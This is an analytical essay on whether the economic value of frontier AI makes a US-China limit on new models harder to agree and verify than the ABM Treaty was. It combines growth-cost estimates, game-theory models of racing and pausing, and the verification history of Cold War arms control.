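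Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but many of them will not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Government agencies can be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the consequences of failing to modernize.

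Steam power had a similar delay. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, decades after James Watt improved the steam engine. Industries that used steam were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and manufacturers had to move their workers into factories to get the full benefit.

If AI follows this pattern, delaying new frontier models would cost little for many years, because businesses would still be learning to use the models they had. Step 3 could then be true without making a limit on new models very expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use their argument to support such a limit. They think AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, so they want governments to focus on deployment and on making society more resilient.

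One could reply that better models will themselves remove some of the obstacles. For example, an agent that can learn a company's software without help needs less preparation from the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the remaining obstacles are mostly regulations, institutions and other constraints outside the technology. They have kept this view as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organizational change to determine the pace.

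### The argument from faster research

The main reason to think frontier AI could be more valuable is its use in science. An AI system that helps an office process invoices raises output once, and the gain stays about the same size. A system that helps scientists make discoveries can raise output repeatedly, because each discovery can lead to new products and further research. Michael Barr, an official at the US Federal Reserve, suggests in *What will AI mean for the labour market?* that AI may become an "invention in the method of invention".

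Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research directly. Their examples include AlphaFold, which researchers use to study proteins, the use of AI coding tools in AI research itself, and what they call the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. New capability is especially valuable in research. A company can process invoices with last year's model, but that model may be unable to solve an open problem in mathematics.

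Some of these results also avoid the slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Other researchers can use a mathematical proof as soon as experts or a computer have checked it. Most discoveries take longer to become useful. A new drug needs clinical trials and a new material needs a factory, so even rapid progress in research could take years to affect GDP.

*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but objects that this does not show the later effects will resemble those of past technologies. This is a fair criticism of any forecast based only on adoption figures from the first few years, but it does not show that the later effects will come faster.

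Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work, would test the two views most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it to produce superintelligence, because outside obstacles would remain, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. In July, Narayanan (2026) repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of this kind.

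### The cost of a one-year delay

A simple calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that work on more capable models stops for one year and then resumes at its previous pace, while businesses continue to adopt existing models. Every later frontier advance then arrives one year late. If new models would have added 1 percent to output each year, output in every later year is about 1 percent lower than it would have been.

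*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, provides a starting point for a low estimate. Workers used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their hours, which implied a total gain in labor productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percent. A low estimate could assume that AI adds 0.4 percent to output every year, a little below the middle of that range, and that a quarter of this comes from new frontier models and the rest from existing models as they spread.

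The high estimate assumes that AI adds 3 percentage points to annual growth and that two-thirds of this comes from new models. US growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Hamilton, so AI would roughly double it. The table also assumes annual output of $30 trillion in the United States and $20 trillion in China, and ignores other growth and compounding.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
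|---|---|---|
| AI's total contribution to annual growth | 0.4 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Part that comes from new frontier models | 0.1 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| US output lost in each later year | $30 billion | $600 billion |
| US output lost over ten years | $300 billion | $6 trillion |
| Chinese output lost in each later year | $20 billion | $400 billion |

The low estimate comes to about $90 a year for each American, and the high estimate to about $1,800. American governments would lose roughly $7.5 billion a year in tax revenue in the low case and $150 billion in the high case. Even the low case differs from 1972, when giving up interceptors saved taxpayers money.

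Both estimates assume that new models affect output immediately. If the models took five years to have an effect, as they might if diffusion is slow, the country would lose no output from lower productivity in the first five years. The losses would also end early if researchers used the pause to prepare and then caught up with the original schedule. The estimates leave out any benefit of waiting, such as more time to make the models safe.

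It also leaves out the immediate effect on investment. If a third of the $697 billion increase in AI hardware spending disappeared for a year, companies would spend about $230 billion less, far more than the annual loss from lower productivity in the low case. The economy would lose less than that, because part of the money pays for imports and some of the workers and materials could move to housing and other construction. A fall in share prices could do more damage by making households spend less.

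The cost of a pause in its first year may be a poor guide to its total cost. Suppose that new models add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year after the pause, and that their contribution rises steadily to 2 points in the tenth year as AI speeds up research. The delay would cost the United States $30 billion in the first year and $600 billion in the tenth, for a total of about $3 trillion. A government that assumed the first year's cost would stay the same would expect a total of only $300 billion.

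## What each side gives up under a mutual limit

If the United States and China both stopped work on new AI models for a year, both would lose output, even if neither cheated. By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union gave up missile defense, each lost a possible advantage over the other, but neither had to fear that the other would gain one. This difference is the strongest theoretical reason to believe step 4 of the objection, that civilian value makes mutual limits much harder to reach and keep.

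### Relative and absolute gains

A relative gain is the benefit of being ahead of a rival, so it disappears when both sides have the same thing. An absolute gain is a benefit a country gets regardless of what its rival has. For example, a new cancer drug saves as many American lives whether or not Chinese hospitals also have it.

An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives an example of a purely relative gain. Building nuclear weapons costs a country 1 unit, and a country that gets them before its rival can take 2 units from that rival. A country that builds alone ends up 1 unit better off. If both build, neither can take anything, and each ends up 1 unit worse off. An agreement not to build saves both countries the expense, and they give up nothing in return.

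Scholars of international relations usually treat relative gains as an obstacle to agreement. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, describes a division between neoliberal institutionalists, who assume that states care mainly about absolute gains and expect more cooperation, and structural realists, who assume that they care largely about relative gains and expect more conflict. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) concludes that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but much less when more states compete. Joseph Grieco, a realist, replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument.

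Step 4 seems to reverse this view, because it treats relative gains as easy to give up and absolute gains as the obstacle. Both views can be correct, because a deal has to be worth having and also has to hold despite each side's temptation to cheat.

### A game between two countries

A simple game separates these two conditions. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and its numbers are not estimates. Two countries each decide whether to build a technology, which counts as 1, or to restrain themselves, which counts as 0. Each country's payoff is:

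m(own − rival) + e(own) − c(own) − r(own + rival)

The letter m stands for the military advantage of having the technology when the rival does not, e for its economic value, c for the cost of building it, and r for the danger each country's program creates for both countries. With missile defense, the danger was a larger buildup of offensive missiles and a greater risk of war in a crisis. With AI, the danger includes people losing control of very capable systems.

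The table works out the payoffs for three cases, all with m = 5 and c = 1.

| Outcome | Payoff to one country | Missile defense (e = 0, r = 1) | AI, low danger (e = 4, r = 1) | AI, high danger (e = 4, r = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | e − c − 2r | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| Only this country builds | m + e − c − r | +3 | +7 | +5 |
| Only the rival builds | −m − r | −6 | −6 | −8 |

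If both countries build, neither gains a military advantage, so m drops out and each gets e − c − 2r. If both hold back, each gets 0. A deal is therefore worth having when 2r > e − c, however large m is.

With missile defense, each country avoids a loss of 3 by agreeing not to build. With low-danger AI, each would give up a gain of 1, so no deal is worth having, even one both sides would keep perfectly. With high-danger AI, a deal is worth having because the danger outweighs the economic value. With e = 4 and c = 1, this happens when r is above 1.5.

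The military advantage matters again when a country considers cheating. A country that builds while its rival keeps the agreement gets m + e − c − r, which comes to 3 for missile defense and 5 for high-danger AI. Building improves its payoff by the same amount if the rival is building too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by building regardless of what the other does, but both are worse off if both build than if neither does.

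Each additional unit of economic value makes a deal worth one unit less and cheating worth one unit more, while an additional unit of military advantage only makes cheating more attractive. This supports step 4, but it doesn't show that no limit on frontier AI is possible, since a large enough danger can still make a deal worthwhile.

### Why anyone would keep such a deal

Even missile defense has a temptation of 3 in this game, yet the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, partly because governments make such choices repeatedly and can respond to each other. If a country cheats on a missile defense agreement for a year and its rival then starts building as well, the cheater gains 3 in the first year and loses 3 each year after, so it is behind by the third year. With high-danger AI, the cheater gains 5 and then loses 3 a year, so it is also behind by the third year, but by less. The cheater stays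 ahead for longer if the rival is slow to notice.

With low-danger AI, the threat to resume building deters neither country, because each gets a payoff of 1 a year when both build.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a RAND paper, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the two countries still sabotage each other when they play only once. So a large absolute gain from cooperating does not guarantee cooperation either.

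### Economic gains that are partly relative

The game treats economic value as entirely absolute, meaning that neither country's gain comes at the other's expense, so it overstates what each side gives up in a deal. When an American company wins a customer from a Chinese competitor, America's gain is partly China's loss. Technical standards work similarly, because the company whose design becomes the standard can collect license fees from the others.

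Suppose half of the 4 points of economic value come from taking business from the rival. If both countries build, these gains cancel, and each country keeps only the other 2 points. Its payoff with low-danger AI is then 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 instead of +1. A deal is therefore worth having even though the danger has not changed, but the temptation to cheat is still 7.

One country's AI can also benefit the other's economy. American companies can run open models from Chinese developers, and medicines that Chinese researchers discover with AI can treat American patients. If each country gained 1 point from the other's AI, both countries building AI would be worth 2 when the danger is low, and they would give up more under a limit.

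Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build this mixture into a model of two companies, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, for example, a company that advances one step alone raises its profit by 35 percent and cuts its rival's by 18 percent. If both advance one step, each gains about 11 percent. Most of the gain from advancing alone is therefore relative, and under a mutual limit each company would give up only the 11 percent.

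### Military gains that are partly absolute

A weapon can also be useful against countries outside the agreement. George W. Bush wanted interceptors to stop missiles from smaller states, and Russian restraint did nothing to reduce that threat. In the game, this benefit counts toward e, even though it is military. Once it is worth more than 3, the United States prefers both sides building missile defenses to neither side building them. The American withdrawal in 2002 fits this pattern, though it involved no large civilian market. A side loses more under a mutual limit when the absolute gain it gives up is larger, whether that gain comes from the economy or from defense against other countries.

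The military advantage cancels completely only if the two sides start level. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose that China is a fifth of a step behind, which costs it 1 point when m = 5. A permanent freeze would hold China at −1. If it expected to catch up while both countries built high-danger AI, it would get −3 without the freeze. China would still prefer the freeze, but by a smaller margin than if it had started level, and it would refuse if the danger were low enough.

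Rivals can also cancel a relative gain without restraint. An essay in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could cooperate so that both obtain transformative AI at about the same time. Neither would dominate the other, and both would keep the economic benefits. This would avoid the main objection to a limit because there would be no limit, but it would not reduce the shared danger unless the two countries also used their cooperation to make the technology safer.

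### Danger that one country can create alone

In the game, each country's restraint removes half of the danger. This may be too optimistic for AI, because a single uncontrollable system could harm everyone. Suppose instead that one builder creates the full danger of 2r and a second adds nothing. The payoffs stay the same when both countries build and when both hold back, so a deal is worth having under the same condition as before.

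The incentive to cheat does change. If r = 5, a country that breaks the agreement while its rival complies gets 5 + 4 − 1 − 10 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets by complying. But if it expects its rival to build, it faces the danger whether or not it builds, so it gains 8 by building too. Two outcomes are now stable, one in which both countries comply and one in which both build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.

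Several writers think AI competition has this structure. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare the stag to preventing dangerous mistakes and keeping the benefits of trade. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns each country a value of 5 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank racing alone below cooperating because they think a race has substantial risks even for the winner.

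*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. It identifies a "suicide region" in which countries deploy early even though they expect to lose by it. Greater danger enlarges this region instead of deterring them. The result resembles the unfavorable outcome of the stag hunt, in which a country that expects its rival to build cannot escape the danger by stopping.

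Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find room for both possibilities. They model two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance across almost all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they draw from surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched countries, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

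- If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race.
- Above about 8.9 times, each country pauses even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage shrinks to 70 percent of its maximum, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller advantage therefore makes a pause easier, as in the simpler game.

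However, this model leaves out the economic loss from delay, which is what the objection is about. It assumes that two countries that both pause have the same chances of winning as two that both race, and that the prize is just as valuable when it arrives later. In the model, a joint pause is therefore always better than a joint race, however bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues note that RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* does account for the returns that investment earns along the way.

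### Disagreement about the danger

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and the United States and China may judge it differently. Suppose AI is worth 4 to each country, but one government believes r = 3 and the other believes r = 1. The first expects a deal to spare it a loss of 3, but the second refuses because it expects to give up a gain of 1.

The worried government could offer the other a concession in return for its agreement. Any concession worth between 1 and 3 would leave both better off by their own estimates. The worried government could also threaten to make building less profitable, which is close to Salib's proposal that the United States prepare to throttle trade. If the threat reduced AI's economic value to the unworried country from 4 to less than 3, that country would prefer the deal too.

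Persuasion might require smaller sacrifices than either. In spring 2026, three American researchers traveled to China to explain the risk of losing control of AI, as they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger has been rising since 2023, but most of their evidence comes from American polls, open letters by researchers, and new safety institutes in Western countries. It shows little about how the Chinese leadership weighs the danger against economic growth.

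### A delay instead of a ban

The game offers a choice between building and never building, but many current proposals would only slow development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers reach a given level of capability. A country that paces its AI development still gets the economic value, but later.

This can make a limit worthwhile where a ban would not be. With low-danger AI, each country gets 1 if both build and 0 if both stop permanently. Suppose each country loses a tenth of the economic value during a delay, reducing it from 4 to 3.6, but researchers have enough time to halve the danger from 2 to 1. Each country then gets 3.6 − 1 − 1 = 1.6. If researchers learn nothing useful during the delay, each country loses 0.4 and faces the same danger later.

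In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when AI capability gets ahead of it. Suppose that two companies' profits would grow 10 percent a year if both developed AI at full speed, and that safety research advances at 60 percent of that speed. Slowing down to match it would reduce each company's profit growth by 4 percentage points a year. The companies are better off slowing down together if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above about 4 percent a year.

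Whether they would pace is harder to predict. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. The companies in their model can see and respond to each other's progress, which helps explain why some of them restrain themselves without a treaty. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

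The benefit of a delay also depends on what happens after it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a race between two countries in which the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if neither slows down. A 12-month mutual pause with safety research reduces this to 27 percent. The leader could get almost the same result, 29 percent, by pausing alone, but after 12 months its rival would overtake it. In this simulation, an agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A 24-month pause reduces the probability to 7 percent if the danger ends once the first country has safely developed the technology. If the second country still goes through its own dangerous period, the probability is 79 percent, almost the same as without a pause.

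These probabilities depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, but a much smaller reduction in risk could justify a one-year delay. By the earlier estimates, the delay would cost the United States between $300 billion and $6 trillion over ten years. If a catastrophe would cost one year of American output, about $30 trillion, the delay would pay for itself by reducing the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in the low case and 20 points in the high case. If the catastrophe would kill much of the population, far smaller reductions would justify the delay.

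### Martin and Kelly's case for restraint

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the illustrative game with high-danger AI, this is true in the sense that both countries prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but not in the sense that each should restrain itself whatever the other does. The second sense would require r to be greater than m + e − c, which is 8 with these numbers. With low-danger AI, the conclusion is false in both senses.

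Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verification would let each country respond to cheating before it had lost much. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained.

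This confidence is enough in a stag hunt, because a country that expects its rival to comply has no reason to cheat. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a country certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 5 by secretly building high-danger AI, so the agreement would also need a credible response to violations.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. If that power matters only against the other party, it is a reason to demand strong verification, but it doesn't make a deal that both sides keep less valuable. If it also brings prosperity or protection against third countries, both sides would give up those benefits, however good the verification.

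## Telling banned activity from permitted activity

Governments that sign a limit need to know whether the other side is complying. When a technology has many legitimate uses, a violation can look like ordinary business, and inspectors who examine the activity closely enough to tell the difference may also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. This difficulty is a second reason to believe step 4 of the objection.

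### Transparency and security

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why countries sign so few arms control agreements when weapons cost so much. Their answer, as summarized in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it threatens the country's security. For some weapons no amount of monitoring meets both conditions, so rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

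*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but visits would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

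Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They use two properties:

- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks, while many military drones look just like civilian ones.
- Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Navies and shipping companies use ships for many purposes, while nuclear technology has only a few uses, however important.

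When banned and permitted versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, a country needs more monitoring to catch a violation. If the technology is also widely integrated into the civilian economy and the military, each inspection exposes more sensitive information. For example, inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones could also learn about its commercial power systems and how many military drones it could build in a war. A technology with both traits falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control, because countries need intrusive inspections but have strong reasons to refuse them.

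### Evidence from 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed the technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They counted 24 and split several at points where the technology changed, which gave 29 cases.

They graded each case high or low on both properties. For distinguishability, they asked whether military and civilian versions look different, whether developers make them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. For integration, they considered the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies tend to spread. They then searched the negotiating history for signs that monitoring or secrecy had caused trouble.

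| Type of technology | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles and on weapons in orbit |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Many agreements, with monitoring from a distance or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
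| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system |

Soviet long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets between the 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. American negotiators therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger, visibly different rockets into space. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers.

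Satellites changed in the opposite direction. By the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on them, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, while American officials worried that inspections would expose sensitive information. Some scholars instead attribute the failure to the end of détente. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments signed an agreement on missiles in June of that year.

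These histories make the theory plausible, but five cases are not much evidence about the dead zone. Grading also involves judgment, and the researchers knew how each negotiation had ended.

The dataset also leaves out the technologies that most resemble AI. Vaynman and Volpe excluded electricity, semiconductors, railroads and high-performance computers because none of them is a weapon by itself. In a quick coding, they graded all four as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no arms control agreement has limited any of them. They warn that counting these cases would exaggerate the effect of the information problem, because governments had little to gain from mutual restraint and competition could leave both sides better off. This is also the economic reason for step 4. So when a general-purpose technology has no limits, it is hard to tell whether governments were unable to monitor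 a limit or never wanted one.

In the dataset, missile defense falls under air defense, a category that runs from 1940 to 2020 and includes anti-aircraft missiles. Vaynman and Volpe rate this category as highly distinguishable, because civilian radar stations have no interceptors beside them. They also rate it as highly integrated, because air defenses protect almost every kind of military force and civilians use radar for tasks such as air traffic control and weather forecasting.

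The grade for integration fits air defense as a whole better than it fits Safeguard, which had a single mission and only a few planned sites. Judged on its own, Safeguard would probably belong with long-range missiles in the easiest group. That would make the ABM Treaty an even weaker precedent for AI.

### Where the ABM Treaty drew its lines

Vaynman and Volpe found little sign that either country worried about confusing missile defenses with civilian radars or research rockets. Missile defenses were harder to distinguish from other military equipment. Both countries had anti-aircraft missiles and early-warning radars that they intended to keep, and both types of equipment could have become part of a missile defense.

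The ABM Treaty barred each side from giving anti-aircraft missiles, or other non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars, the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode", a phrase it did not define. In April 1972 the American delegation gave its own interpretation, which appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). A missile would count as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it flew against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile, or reached an altitude inconsistent with shooting down aircraft. A radar would count if it measured such a target during reentry, but radars used for range safety would not. The statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union.

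An early-warning radar that detects incoming missiles can also help guide interceptors, and no one can tell from its exterior which use its operators intend. The treaty therefore required both countries to build any new early-warning radars along the edge of their territory, facing outward. A radar there can warn of an attack, but it is exposed and poorly placed to guide the defense of the interior.

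The two delegations also agreed to limit large phased-array radars. A radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters could not exceed three million. A radar that emitted 10,000 watts through an antenna of 300 square meters would be exactly at the limit. Radars above the limit were allowed at the permitted missile defense sites, at test ranges, for early warning on the border, and for tracking objects in space or verifying agreements.

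Satellites can observe or analysts can estimate a radar's location, direction and size, but the exemption for space tracking depended on the radar's purpose.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1979 the Soviet government approved a new group of early-warning radars, including one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It faced northeast across Soviet territory, far from the border in that direction. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that Moscow hoped to avoid problems with the ABM Treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking station.

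The claim had some basis. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union would certainly have used the radar to track objects in space, but points out that it was of the same type as two early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. According to Gertz, in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, however, a secret American report concluded that the radar would close the last gap in Soviet warning coverage and could not track space launches.

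The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar through its own intelligence and began to protest in 1983. Soviet officials responded by complaining about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, outside American territory. By December 1986 they were admitting in internal papers that their own radar broke the siting rule, but they kept defending it in public.

In August 1988 the Soviet official Viktor Karpov informally suggested that the two countries run the radar station together to track objects in deep space, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American delegation insisted that the station be dismantled. In the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the delegation threatened to declare a material breach and ruled out new agreements on strategic weapons while the radar stood.

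Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally admitted the violation in October 1989. He told the Soviet parliament that the station was "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began the following May.

The argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years, and much of it concerned whether the radar had a permitted purpose. Vaynman and Volpe instead describe a short debate that had nothing to do with doubts about the radar's military nature. They are right that nobody mistook it for a civilian facility. American negotiators partly blamed the treaty's drafting. They wrote in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* that the failure to agree on criteria in 1972 had provided the "cover story" for Krasnoyarsk.

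The treaty survived because the violation was slow and easy to see. Large radars take years to build, and one unfinished station could not defend the country. The United States had time to protest, wait and apply pressure without losing much security.

### Theater and strategic defenses

The boundary between strategic and theater missile defenses also became a problem in the 1990s. The treaty covered defenses against "strategic" ballistic missiles but never defined the word. The United States wanted theater defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, and a good theater interceptor might also stop some strategic missiles.

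The United States and Russia settled on a general approach in November 1995 and signed detailed agreements on September 26, 1997, according to a Federation of American Scientists list of documents. The agreements, which never took effect, replaced the undefined word with numbers. They allowed interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second, provided they were tested only against targets with speeds up to 5 kilometers per second and ranges up to 3,500 kilometers. Faster interceptors faced the same limits on test targets, but the two governments did not agree on whether such systems complied with the treaty.

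Even this partial answer took 25 years to reach, and it concerned a weapon with no civilian market. Similar questions could arise much sooner for frontier AI, because developers change their methods every few months.

### How AI compares

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors might need to examine an AI system's code to learn whether it serves a military purpose, and governments would refuse because the code could also reveal weaknesses in many other systems. They think rules about behavior have a better chance than rules about capabilities, although a government could then respond only after the damage was done.

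Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is "unlikely to succeed", but they are more hopeful about a limit on superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centers, which satellites could see. They also argue that a system nobody has built cannot be integrated into the economy. Countries could reduce the risk of exposing other secrets by keeping the computers that train such systems separate from those that run military AI.

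This argument works better for a secret government project than for the AI industry of 2026. Private companies own many of the largest data centers and use them to train models they intend to sell. The chips, engineers and methods that would produce superintelligence are already part of the economy, though superintelligence itself may not be. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or greatly reduce the computing power it requires.

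Still, the dead zone argument applies less directly to a limit on frontier AI than to a ban on military AI. A limit on building more capable models would cover an army and a software company alike, so inspectors would need to know whether a data center was training a model above the limit or running existing models for customers, but not what a model was for. That question is narrower, much like whether a radar exceeds three million watt-square meters. Compliance would be harder to check if the agreement exempted some purposes, such as medical research, because a developer could then describe a banned project as a permitted one.

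Even detecting a training run is difficult. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement by Claude's developer, Anthropic, supports having the option of a coordinated slowdown. But it warns that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", that the inputs are general-purpose, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. The report treats detection as a lower standard than verification, and notes that earlier verification systems took decades to build, though Anthropic does not regard the problem as impossible. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, objects that the report never mentions China, whose cooperation a global pause would require.

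Anthropic's warning and the claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to see are partly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Large data centers and missile silos are both hard to hide. Finding an unauthorized silo is enough to establish a violation, but finding a data center is not, because data centers are legal and the violation would depend on what the computers were doing.

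Daley therefore places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster with thousands of advanced chips resembles a silo because it needs a lot of power, cooling and networking equipment, and its chips come from a small number of suppliers. But it also resembles a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, because one cluster can serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs in the same week.

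Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. Even this would require quick detection, because if inspectors find a secret run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to prevent it. By contrast, the United States had six years to respond to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

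### How much confidence is enough

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could work even if it is far from perfect, because they see the race to superintelligence as a stag hunt. The earlier stag hunt example shows how much confidence a country would need. With r = 5, a country ends up 2 points worse off if it cheats on a compliant rival, and 8 points worse off if it complies while the rival cheats. If p is the probability that the rival is complying, then complying is the better choice when 2p > 8(1 − p), or when p is above 80 percent.

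If the danger is twice as large (r = 10), cheating on a compliant rival leaves a government 12 points worse off instead of 2, and p only has to be above 40 percent. Greater danger makes weak monitoring easier to accept, as Katzke and Futerman claim. But at a moderate level of danger, a government would still need fairly strong evidence and have to ask for more access to get it.

### Military and commercial secrets

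To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a cluster has, how the operator connects them, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley points out that the answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. The answers could also reveal how a leading AI company organizes its most valuable work.

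Some of this information is mainly military, such as the location of computers that an intelligence agency uses, and some is purely commercial, such as a company's prices and customers. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces, and almost as much about protecting their economic power.

Concerns about commercial secrecy have usually changed agreements more than prevented them. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and West Germany feared industrial espionage by nuclear inspectors, but governments still reached agreement in both cases. When the anti-satellite talks failed, American officials were worried about military secrets as well as commercial ones.

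A rough calculation suggests why a government might tolerate some commercial risk. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each year of leaking a method that earns an American company $5 billion a year. The expected loss is $500 million. By the earlier estimates, a one-year delay in frontier AI would cost the United States between $30 billion and $600 billion in each later year, so the expected loss from a leak would add less than 2 percent to that cost even in the low case. If ten companies had similar secrets, the expected loss would add about 17 percent in the low case and less than 1 percent in the high case. Each company would weigh the risk differently, since it would bear its own loss alone.

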